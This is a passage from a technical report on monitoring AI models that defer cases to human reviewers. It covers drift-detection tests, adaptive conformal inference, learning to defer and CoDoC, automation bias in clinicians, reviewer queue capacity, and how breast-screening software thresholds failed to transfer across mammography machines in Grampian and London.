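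The average error rate since deployment responds slowly after a long period of few errors. If 1,000 audited cases had an error rate of 2% and the rate then jumps to 6%, the average reaches 4% only after another 1,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time point and stopping when any of them raises an alarm. This version limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

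Labels from a second model can shorten the wait for an alarm. Zhang and colleagues have the second model judge many unlabelled outputs and use a few human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the second model marks 5% of 1,500 accepted outputs as wrong. On 100 audited outputs, it marks 4 as wrong, while people find 7. The corrected estimate is 5% + (7% − 4%) = 8%. In the image test, with one human label and 15 unlabelled images per step, this method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for human labels alone. For a small language model whose error rate passed the limit at step 280, the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. The gain is modest but needs no extra human work. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is, but a more accurate one shortens the wait. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at about step 509 with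 the weakest of five second models and step 450 with the strongest.

A *conformal test martingale* tests for any change in the scores by betting against the assumption that nothing has changed. Each new labelled case gets a p-value, the share of cases with a nonconformity score at least as high as its own. Without a shift, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler who bets on low p-values starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and one of 0.9 by 0.6. Without a shift, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row from the start would trigger it.

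This test also raises alarms over harmless changes, such as an influx of young patients who are easy to diagnose. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces these false alarms by applying importance weights when the mix of inputs changes. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If both martingales raise alarms, the new inputs are probably too different for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

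On medical-spending data with a harmful shift, their martingales needed about 115 labelled cases to raise an alarm, compared with 475 to 537 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. At 14 audits a day, that means about eight days instead of five weeks. The advantage shrinks to 102 cases against 111 when both methods limit only the frequency of false alarms. For a threshold meant to cap selective risk, the test on the error rate is the better basis for action, because its alarm means that the cap is in doubt. A martingale works better as an early prompt to audit more.

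### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a deployer can adjust the prediction sets after every case. In Gibbs and Candès (2021), *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the update is

next level = current level + γ(α − err),

where α is the target share of misses and err is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not. The level takes the place of α when the method builds the next set, so a miss makes later sets larger. With α = 0.10 and the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

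| Case | Level used | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | hit | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | hit | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | miss | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | hit | 0.0970 |
| 5 | 0.0970 | miss | 0.0925 |

Suppose that after a shift, the sets miss twice as often as their level implies. At a level of 0.10 the miss rate jumps to 20%, and the level has to fall to 0.05 to bring the miss rate back to 10%. On average, each case closes 1% of the remaining gap, so the miss rate falls to 15% after about 70 cases and 11% after about 230. A step size of 0.05 would bring it to 11% in about 22 cases. But at a level of 0.05, two misses in a row would push the level below zero, where the set has to contain every possible answer.

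Whatever the shift, the average miss rate over T cases stays within about 181/T of the target for these settings. That bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases, but 18 points after 1,000, which is too loose to be informative. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices, where the outcome is known the next day. Their method kept the coverage of its prediction sets near 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 crisis, when fixed sets failed to do so.

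*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a guarantee holding only on average over the stream is weaker than the usual one. For example, a miss rate of 28% on 1,000 cases and 8% on the other 9,000 still averages 10%. The rule makes such compensation more likely, because a run of hits makes later sets smaller and so more likely to miss. Deployers should therefore also track the worst stretch. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* by reporting the largest deviation from the target in any window of 100 or 250 cases.

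They also examined what happens when each outcome arrives τ cases late. The update then splits into τ interleaved sequences, each updated only from its own cases. With τ = 40, the bound grows from 181/T to about 7,240/T, so reaching the same bound takes 40 times as many cases. In their simulations, delay made no difference when the errors were independent and there was no shift. After an abrupt shift, longer delays led to deeper drops in coverage.

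Adaptive conformal inference is a poor fit for most abstention thresholds because it needs an outcome for every case, including accepted ones, and controls set coverage instead of selective risk. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) offers a closer fit, with an abstention rule that targets selective risk and learns from feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In practice, users who give feedback are not a random sample, and patients can't report a missed cancer before it is found.

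### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the deployer can tighten the threshold, recalibrate the scores or suspend automation. The earlier calculation for an error rate "below 5%" at 90% confidence gives the number of labels needed for confirmation.

| Response | Labels needed to act | Labels needed to confirm the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the threshold | none | 45 accepted cases without an error, or 184 with up to five | confident errors remain |
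| Recalibrate the scores | tens per domain, all from after the shift | the same number of fresh accepted cases | a poor ranking stays poor |
| Suspend automation | none | the same number of cases that the model would have accepted | reviewers may be overwhelmed |

Tightening the threshold is the natural first step when the audited errors cluster just above it. If errors occur at all scores, tightening mainly adds reviews. Recalibration makes sense when the scores still rank cases well but their values have shifted. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring on a rolling window and repeating the threshold search when drift passes a preset limit. It describes this as inexpensive because the search involves no training, but labeling is the main expense, and frequent searches weaken the guarantee. With δ = 0.10, a deployer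 who recalibrates every month could expect about one threshold a year to miss its target.

Suspending acceptance and deferring every case can raise the expected cost. At the earlier costs, deferring a case costs 6, while accepting one with a 4% chance of error has an expected cost of 4. A rise in selective risk from 2% to 4% therefore justifies reviewing the cases near the threshold, some of which probably have an error risk above 6%, but not deferring everything. Suspension lowers the expected cost once selective risk passes 6%. It is also sensible when errors share a cause or nobody yet knows how bad the problem is.

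Turning automation off also provides labels faster. Reviewers label all 700 of the cases that the model would have accepted that day, as many as a 2% audit yields in 50 days, but their daily workload rises from 300 cases to 1,000. Suspending automation for one domain, or for a random tenth of the accepted cases, gives much of the same information with a manageable workload.

Tightening a threshold should require less authority than loosening it. The senior reviewer on duty should be able to tighten the threshold or suspend automation immediately, because a false alarm would only cause some unnecessary reviews. Loosening the threshold or resuming automation should require fresh labels and the approval of the person accountable for the errors, such as a hospital's clinical lead. Neither the vendor nor a manager whose budget depends on high coverage should make that decision alone. The organisation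 should agree on the alarm limits before deployment, when nobody yet has a reason to explain an alarm away.

### Changing the model version

When a vendor updates a model, the deployer can know the date of the shift in advance. Even if the new version is more accurate, the old threshold may accept a different share of cases, and the error rate among those cases may also differ. After DERM's update in April 2022, the share of Birmingham patients eligible for discharge rose by more than half, though the mix of patients may also have changed.

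The best evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to the threshold comes from a comparison of different models. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a combined success rate of 76% for model and reviewers, GPT-5.4 had to defer 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A deployer who switched from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.4 on the strength of their accuracy would need about a third more reviews. Two versions of one model may differ less, but the deployer has to measure that before switching:

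1. Collect recent cases with reliable labels from every domain. Include audited accepted cases, weighted by their chance of selection, because an archive of deferred cases contains only what the old version found difficult.
2. Run both versions on these cases with the same settings, and save every output and score.
3. Compare coverage and selective risk at the old threshold in each domain, and examine the cases that only the new version accepts.
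4. Choose a new threshold on one part of the cases, then test it on the rest without further changes.
5. Run the new version alongside the old one on live cases before it decides any. After the switch, audit more accepted cases for the first few weeks and keep the old version available.

Step 4 requires little computing. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, the decision to accept or defer comes after the model has finished, so a deployer can try many thresholds on the same saved outputs. But if the chosen threshold fails its test and the deployer adjusts it, they need new cases to test it again.

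The comparison in step 3 can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the average. Suppose the old version accepts 1,000 of 2,000 cases at a threshold of 0.94, with 20 errors. The new version accepts the same 1,000 with the same errors, plus another 300 with 26 errors. Its selective risk is 3.5%, below a 5% limit. But the additional cases have an error rate of 8.7%. Accepting one costs 8.7 on average and deferring it costs 6, so the new version needs a stricter threshold.

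Saeed and colleagues build a similar precaution into SHIFT-JEV, which updates its model only if accuracy improves on the newest labelled cases without getting worse on earlier kinds. This guards against forgetting, but the threshold still needs to be checked separately. A hospital could also compare two software versions on the sets of difficult mammograms with confirmed diagnoses that Britain's breast screening programme keeps for assessing its radiologists. These sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the comparison can reveal a loss of sensitivity but can't predict the deferral rate.

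All this depends on knowing when the version changes. A deployer who uses a model over the internet should ask for a fixed version and notice of updates. Deployers can also rerun the same small set of cases every day, which requires no labels. If the scores move by more than they normally vary between runs, something in the system has changed.

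## The people who receive deferred cases

When a chatbot answers "I don't know", it avoids a possible mistake. When a hospital or an insurer defers a case, a person decides it, and that person's mistakes replace the model's. The error rate of the whole system is

φ · R + (1 − φ) · h_D,

where φ is coverage, R is selective risk and h_D is the reviewers' error rate on deferred cases. Deferral lowers the total only if h_D is below the model's own error rate on the same cases. In the ten invented cases used earlier, a threshold of 0.90 deferred six, and the model had three of those wrong. A reviewer who gets two of the six wrong lowers the overall error rate from 30% to 20%. One who gets four wrong raises it to 40%, although selective risk is still zero. Chatrath and colleagues therefore evaluate human review as part of the system, because a deferral rate alone doesn't reveal what happens to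 the deferred cases.

The argument for deferral assumes that deferred cases are hard for the model and that people do better on them than the model does, have time for them, and stay attentive.

### Where people do better than the model

Deferred cases are usually harder for the model, because any confidence score that is even slightly better than chance at separating correct answers from errors sends people a larger share of the model's errors. Many are also rare. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A specialist may find such cases easy even though the model has seen few of them.

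Good evidence shows that people and models make different mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compares software with radiologists on brain scans. The software missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, with no overlap. But an abstention threshold can send the software's missed bleeds to radiologists only if the software's confidence was low on those scans.

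### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold treats reviewers as equally reliable on every case. *Learning to defer* also predicts where the reviewer is likely to be wrong. According to Doku, Madras and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a way to make people and models working together more accurate and fairer.

Suppose a model has 0.90 confidence in its answers on two insurance files, and a review costs 4% as much as an error. One file is a handwritten form, which the reviewer gets right 97% of the time, and the other is a long calculation, which the reviewer gets right 80% of the time. By the earlier cost formula, the model should decide the form only if its confidence is above 0.93, and the calculation only if it is above 0.76. The form should therefore go to the reviewer and the calculation should stay with the model, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.94 would defer both.

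Let f(x) be the model's output for case x, m the person's answer and y the correct one, and let d(x) equal 1 for a deferred case and 0 for an accepted one. If reviews are free, the aim is to minimise the error rate of the team,

E[(1 − d(x)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + d(x) · 1{m ≠ y}],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best rule, which is to defer when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer.

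A network can't easily learn this rule by counting errors, because the count doesn't change smoothly as training adjusts the network. Mozannar and Sontag solved the problem in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among the answers and "defer", and training minimises

−ln q_y − 1{m = y} · ln q_defer,

where q_y is the share of the correct answer. Training thus rewards a larger share for "defer" only on cases that the person got right. If answer k is correct with probability p_k and the person is right with probability c, the average loss is lowest when q_k = p_k / (1 + c) and q_defer = c / (1 + c). "Defer" then has the largest share exactly when c is higher than every p_k. For the handwritten form, "defer" gets 0.49 and the model's answer 0.46. For the calculation, the model's answer gets 0.50 and "defer" 0.44.

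The method needs more data than a threshold does, because each training case requires a person's decision as well as the correct answer. The extra data is worth collecting when reviewers are much better at some kinds of case than at others. If they are about equally reliable on cases near the threshold, a fixed threshold does nearly as well.

### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model they have bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that leaves the model unchanged and learns only which of the model's scores should lead to a deferral. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the confirmed diagnosis and the clinicians' decision.

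Suppose the model calls a mammogram suspicious above a certain cut-off. Below that cut-off, a clinician would find some cancers that the model misses but would also raise some false alarms. CoDoC defers at score z when

λ · P(z, clinician flags | cancer) > (1 − λ) · P(z, clinician flags | no cancer),

where λ is the weight given to finding cancers. Above the cut-off, it makes the reverse comparison, between false alarms that the clinician would correct and cancers that the clinician would wrongly clear. CoDoC smooths these distributions first, because with few cancers many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well. On large datasets, the results were nearly identical to those of a plain search for the best thresholds. Smoothing helped on a small one.

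The largest breast-screening test of CoDoC used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. CoDoC let the model decide most cases and deferred the rest to this full process. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%. On American mammograms, with another developer's model, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% compared with a single radiologist, and human readings fell by 53%. Sensitivity was 96.7% for both, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so each found about 29.

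For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays in Bangladesh. The researchers then checked whether any rule based on the score could have improved the other two. They allowed up to ten separate bands of deferred scores and fitted them directly to the test cases, so the result is an upper limit on what deferral could achieve. The gain was still almost nothing, because those two systems were much better than the radiologists and their scores couldn't be used to identify the cases on which the radiologists did better. A deployer can run the same check on past cases before hiring reviewers.

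All these results come from simulations. The clinicians made their decisions outside a deferral system, so CoDoC's figures depend on the assumption that people decide the same way when they know a model has passed a case to them.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that divides liver scans between a model and a radiologist. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. The system cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74–92%. Its accuracy index was 0.92 on internal tests and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external tests.

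### When staff or cases change

CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions it had not seen before. Transferring it to a new hospital was harder, as the diagnostic model did worse on American women from a population it had not been trained on. The researchers refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local examinations, including 139 with cancer. The call-back rate was then 96 per 1,000, compared with 127 for a single radiologist, and the system needed 55% fewer human readings.

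The same reader's performance can also change during a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They trained a deferral system to account for such changes and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. The system deferred less as the radiologist tired, and the average AUROC of the system and radiologist together rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The gain in practice may be smaller, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

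In an image-classification test that copied the accuracy patterns of three real annotators, the system gained 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. Withholding all feedback about the annotator's recent mistakes reduced the gain by at most 0.4 points, so a fixed timetable could provide most of the benefit when people tire predictably. Feedback matters more when performance drops unexpectedly, but it comes only from deferred cases. A system that has stopped deferring to a tired person therefore gets no evidence of when that person has recovered. Deferring less to tired people also gives the model more authority when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

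*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a harder problem, in which the set of available experts also changes. In its most difficult tests, an expert's accuracy can drift anywhere between perfect and random.

### "The model defers to you"

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people decide normally after a deferral. In the study, 259 American clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions based on 45 real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

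Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. In the next six cases, half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

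| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. They also still saw the model's predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the deferred one. The share of needed treatments not given was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and 2 points higher among those who had. The clinicians who had used one also included more physicians and were older, so prior use may not explain the difference.

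The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. If the accuracy figures are right, a hospital that measured its clinicians without AI would estimate their error rate at 38% when it was 45%. The cost formula would then set the hospital's threshold seven percentage points too high.

The study used an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. Pesenti and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment on a conservation task. In that experiment, Bondi and colleagues found in 2022 that people shown the model's prediction on a deferred case were drawn towards it.

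Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, argue that reviewers should still get some help. Their language model sends each deferred medical report with a probability of disease and the main reason for and against the diagnosis. In their pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers gave their own answer first and saw this guidance only if they disagreed with the model. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen on pretrial risk assessment in which people also made their own estimate first. They did better when they saw the algorithm's score only where it was likely to beat their estimate than when they always saw it. Asking reviewers for their own answer first is probably the safest design, and it also lets the deployer measure how accurate they are without help.

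### Attention and complacency

Deferral can change people's accuracy even if they never see the model's output. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. All the images were cases that a deferral system had passed on, but the proportion of smooth galaxies varied between groups. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on not-smooth galaxies was also lower when they made up most of the images. Overall accuracy was about 65% in the two uneven groups, compared with 75% in the even one.

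Participants may have expected a more even mix. After a long run of identical answers, those in the uneven groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy didn't decline over the 150 images. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect, but they did not test this.

Trained screeners have the opposite problem. They overlook targets more often when targets are rare, according to earlier studies of airport security and mammography. A deferred queue may reduce this effect because targets make up a larger share of it. If collapsed lungs had been as common in the X-ray test as in training, they would have made up 3% of all images and between 12% and 15% of deferred ones.

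Complacency is a particular risk when people check outputs that are usually right. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about complacency. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, only 7.7% of final answers differed from both answers the AI systems had suggested. This is weak evidence of complacency, because people working alone got only slightly more than a third of the questions right, so following the AI was usually sensible. Jabbour and colleagues' study is stronger evidence of harm from overreliance, since clinicians did worse with wrong predictions than with none.

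Deferral reduces this risk because people decide the cases themselves instead of approving the model's answers. The risk returns when people audit accepted cases, where nearly all of the model's answers are correct. This is another reason to hide the model's output from auditors until they have decided.

### How readers change the threshold

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculate how the right threshold for mammography depends on the radiologists. They used 114,229 past examinations from one centre, including 864 in women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Mirai, an openly available model, gave each examination a risk score. In the simulation, nobody reads examinations with scores at or below the threshold, and radiologists read the rest.

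Some of the unread examinations contain cancers that the radiologists had caught. On the other hand, radiologists with fewer examinations to read might find some cancers that they had previously missed. The number of extra missed cancers is

A − g · B,

where A is the number of previously caught cancers that now go unread, B is the number of previously missed cancers that radiologists still read, and g is the share of B that they now find. The programme breaks even when g = A/B.

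| Threshold | Caseload removed | A | B | Extra missed, g = 0 | Extra missed, g = 30% | Extra missed, g = 70% | Break-even g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 30 | −9 | −60 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 65 | 34 | −8 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | 141 | 121 | 95 | none |

The caseload can fall by 36% with no net increase in missed cancers if radiologists find 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in the remaining examinations, and by 53% if they find 70%. The threshold of 0.20 comes from a standard criterion that maximises the sum of the model's sensitivity and specificity. Using it would lead to more missed cancers even if radiologists found every cancer in the examinations they read.

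The values of g are assumptions, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that the true value is unknown. At a threshold of 0.05, a g of 30% would mean that radiologists catch 89% of the cancers in the examinations they read, instead of 84%. At 0.09, a g of 70% would raise the share they catch from 86% to 96%. The second increase looks optimistic, because cancers would still make up only 1.4% of the examinations, up from 0.8%. A screening programme should measure g with its own radiologists before relying on any improvement.

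A break-even total also hides the fact that some patients are harmed while others benefit. At a threshold of 0.05 and a g of 30%, 30 women lose a timely diagnosis and about 39 others gain one. The programme would also spare 2,444 healthy women a call-back, but radiologists who expect more cancers may call back more of the healthy women whose examinations they still read.

### When the queue floods

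In the earlier staffing example, 300 of each day's 1,000 cases scored below a threshold of 0.94. Suppose the team can review 330 a day. A new scanner then lowers every score by 0.02 without affecting the model's accuracy, and 120 cases a day that used to score between 0.94 and 0.96 fall below the threshold. Deferrals rise to 420, so the backlog grows by 90 cases a day.

| Working days after the change | Backlog | Wait for a new case |
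|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cases | 0.3 days |
| 5 | 450 cases | 1.4 days |
| 20 | 1,800 cases | 5.5 days |

If the deployer fixes the problem after 20 days, the team can spare only 30 reviews a day for the backlog and needs another 60 working days to clear it.

Waits grow long even before a team reaches its limit, because cases arrive unevenly. For one reviewer with random arrivals and handling times, the average wait before a review starts is

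ρ / (1 − ρ) × average handling time,

where ρ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. If a review takes ten minutes, the average wait is 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and 190 minutes at 95%. A larger team has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as it approaches full capacity.

Lowering the threshold to 0.92 would restore the old workload. This is right if only the scores have changed, but dangerous if the new scans are harder to read. The reviewers' decisions can help show which has happened. If only the scores have changed and the old ones were calibrated, the model should be wrong on about 6 of the 120 newly deferred cases. The deployer can lower the threshold if reviewers find about 6 errors, but should keep the extra reviews if they find 20. Reviewers should therefore start with a random sample of the new cases instead of leaving them at the back of the queue.

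Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, received a surge of requests from its cars in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, and later announced an update to let them cross such junctions "more decisively". Average demand would have been a poor guide to staffing, because one event triggered requests from many cars at once.

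The order of the queue also affects how long urgent cases wait. In *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, Baruah and Rathore (2026) simulated a radiology department that read head scans in order of their probability of bleeding rather than arrival. Patients with bleeds waited much less, with little delay for the others. But reordering adds no capacity, so if the backlog keeps growing, the cases at the bottom may never be reviewed. A deployer should decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time. A driverless taxi can park and a routine mammogram can wait a few days, but a card payment needs an answer within seconds.

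## Medicine: thresholds in screening, triage and clinical advice

Breast screening provides the best records of what happens when a threshold set in one place is used in another. Screening software scores each mammogram for suspicion of cancer and recommends calling a woman back for more tests if her score is above a threshold. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so nearly all the women near any threshold are healthy, and a small shift in the scores can add thousands of unnecessary call-backs.

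### Two thresholds for one Scottish service

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* (2023) describes a test of Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron, on past mammograms from Grampian in north-east Scotland. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1, and the vendor supplied a threshold of 0.1117. On 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019, a service using this threshold would have called back 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the real service called back.

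The scores ranked examinations well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for cancers found at screening. But Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on the mammography machine Grampian used, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. It had calibrated Mia on several other machines, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia.

Kheiron then received a labelled sample of 16,204 local examinations and computed a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, Mia's call-back rate on each of four machines jumped when that machine's own software was updated. Monthly call-back rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the update and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it, about three times as high. Nobody had modified Mia, and the first radiologist's call-back rate hardly changed.

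The vendor therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old machine software and 0.4319 for images from the new. A woman with a score of 0.35 would be called back only if the machine that took her mammogram ran the old software. The study's code dates the first update to September 2016 and the next to February 2019, so the service would have needed both thresholds at once for more than two years.

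The new thresholds lowered the call-back rate from 48.3% to 13.0% on the 45,444 examinations not used to set them. They also lowered the number of cancers caught from 298 to 277 out of 303, which is about 760 fewer call-backs for each additional cancer missed. The first radiologist had caught 261 of the 303 cancers and called back 5.4% of the women.

A call-back rate of 13.0% is still above the 9% that British screening standards allow, partly because of the vendor's formula. It set the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal, so the program would misclassify the same share of healthy women as of women with cancer. For a program of this quality, that share is roughly one in ten. Since almost all the women are healthy, the call-back rate must be about 10% or more, however rare cancer is. The formula doesn't account for the consequences of each kind of mistake or the number of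 women the clinic can see.

The threshold for the new machine software was also set using weaker labels. The calibration set contained only 97 cancers, and many of the women counted as healthy had not yet had their usual three-year follow-up screening. Even with two thresholds, call-back rates on the four main machines varied from 11.9% to 14.5%, more than chance would explain.

### A reset after two weeks in London

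Google had the same problem with its own system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running it at 12 sites of two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, with starting thresholds set on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending call-backs for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the first radiologist's rate.

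The researchers' rule for resetting the threshold was that the system's call-back rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's, and the predicted number of arbitrations (third opinions when two readers disagree) should stay below 2.5 times the existing number. The table compares the results with those from Grampian.

| Service and threshold | Software's call-back rate | First radiologist's call-back rate |
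|---|---|---|
| Grampian, vendor's threshold | 47.7% | 5.4% |
| Grampian, interim threshold, old machine software | 8.3–13.2% a month | 3.8–6.9% a month |
| Grampian, interim threshold, new machine software | 23.8–38.6% a month | 2.5–7.9% a month |
| Grampian, separate thresholds | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| London service 1, starting threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| London service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
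| London service 2, starting threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| London service 2, after the reset | 10% | 4.7% |

After the reset, the first London service just met the two-point limit. The second exceeded it by more than three points, so one adjustment was not enough.

The researchers relied on call-back rates because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. Service 1 had read 1,358 examinations under the starting threshold, which is enough to estimate a call-back rate to within about two percentage points, but a sample of that size contains only about ten cancers. Call-back rates don't measure sensitivity, so resetting the threshold this way is risky if the new images are harder to read.

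In London the ranking did stay accurate. The AUROC, calculated separately for each breast, was 0.98 in both the older and the new data. The new figure is based on only 73 cancers, all found at that screening, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to newer machines. In their older data, the system's call-back rate was 6.3% for images from the Lorad Selenia and 10.9% for images from the Selenia Dimensions, the same two models as in the Grampian study. Radiologists had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women screened had changed.

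In both places, the ranking carried over but the threshold did not. The London evidence for this is stronger, because the Grampian paper reports a single AUROC for the whole period instead of one for each version of the machine software. The bad thresholds did not affect anyone's care, because the Grampian researchers used old records and the London system had no influence on how radiologists read the mammograms.

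Kelly and colleagues also ran a larger test on 115,973 past examinations from five English services, which shows how one threshold can work differently for two groups of women. Radiologists call back far more women at a first screening, when they have no earlier images for comparison. First readers had called back 11.8% of first-time attenders and about 4.5% of returning women. Google's system used one threshold per service for both groups and recommended calling back 7.1% of first-time attenders and about 6.4% of returning women. It would have spared many first-time attenders a needless visit but called back more of the returning women. A service could reduce these extra call-backs by setting a higher threshold for returning women, while keeping most of the benefit for first-time attenders.

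The same test shows why arbitrations were limited. In a simulation where the system replaced the second radiologist, ordinary readings fell by 46% and total reading time by 32%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%. Too low a threshold would have added more arbitrations and saved less time.

### Reusing the old thresholds on live patients

Grampian began using a newer version of Mia on current patients in February 2023. The vendor recommended recalibrating it first, but de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that time and governance constraints prevented this. They reused thresholds from the service's older data and paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study. At the main threshold, Mia recommended calling back 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. Pausing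 the changes probably helped keep the two figures close, but a service can't put off updates for long.

Two radiologists read every examination as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If they cleared a woman whom Mia flagged for recall, radiologists reviewed her mammogram again. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The radiologists called back 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found through the usual readings. Nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less.

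De Vries and colleagues also simulated other uses of the same program, with four thresholds from the vendor. The table shows changes relative to ordinary double reading.

| Use of Mia | Human readings | Call-backs | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after two radiologists (live) | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| Replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first, strictest threshold | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |
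| Replaces the second radiologist only when both would clear the woman | −37% | −12.2% | no change |
| The previous use combined with the extra check | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |

The saving of 31% assumes that one person does each extra review. If three people do it together, the saving falls to 19%. The simulations also assume that radiologists would read just as well with a different workload. The evidence on attention in the previous section gives some reason to doubt that.

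A threshold applies only to the cases that reach the model. In Grampian, a coding error ended some computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and images from 4,992 women never reached Mia. Another 1,260 examinations fell outside Mia's approved use. A manager who had planned staffing from the simulated savings alone would have had far too few staff.

### Three large screening studies

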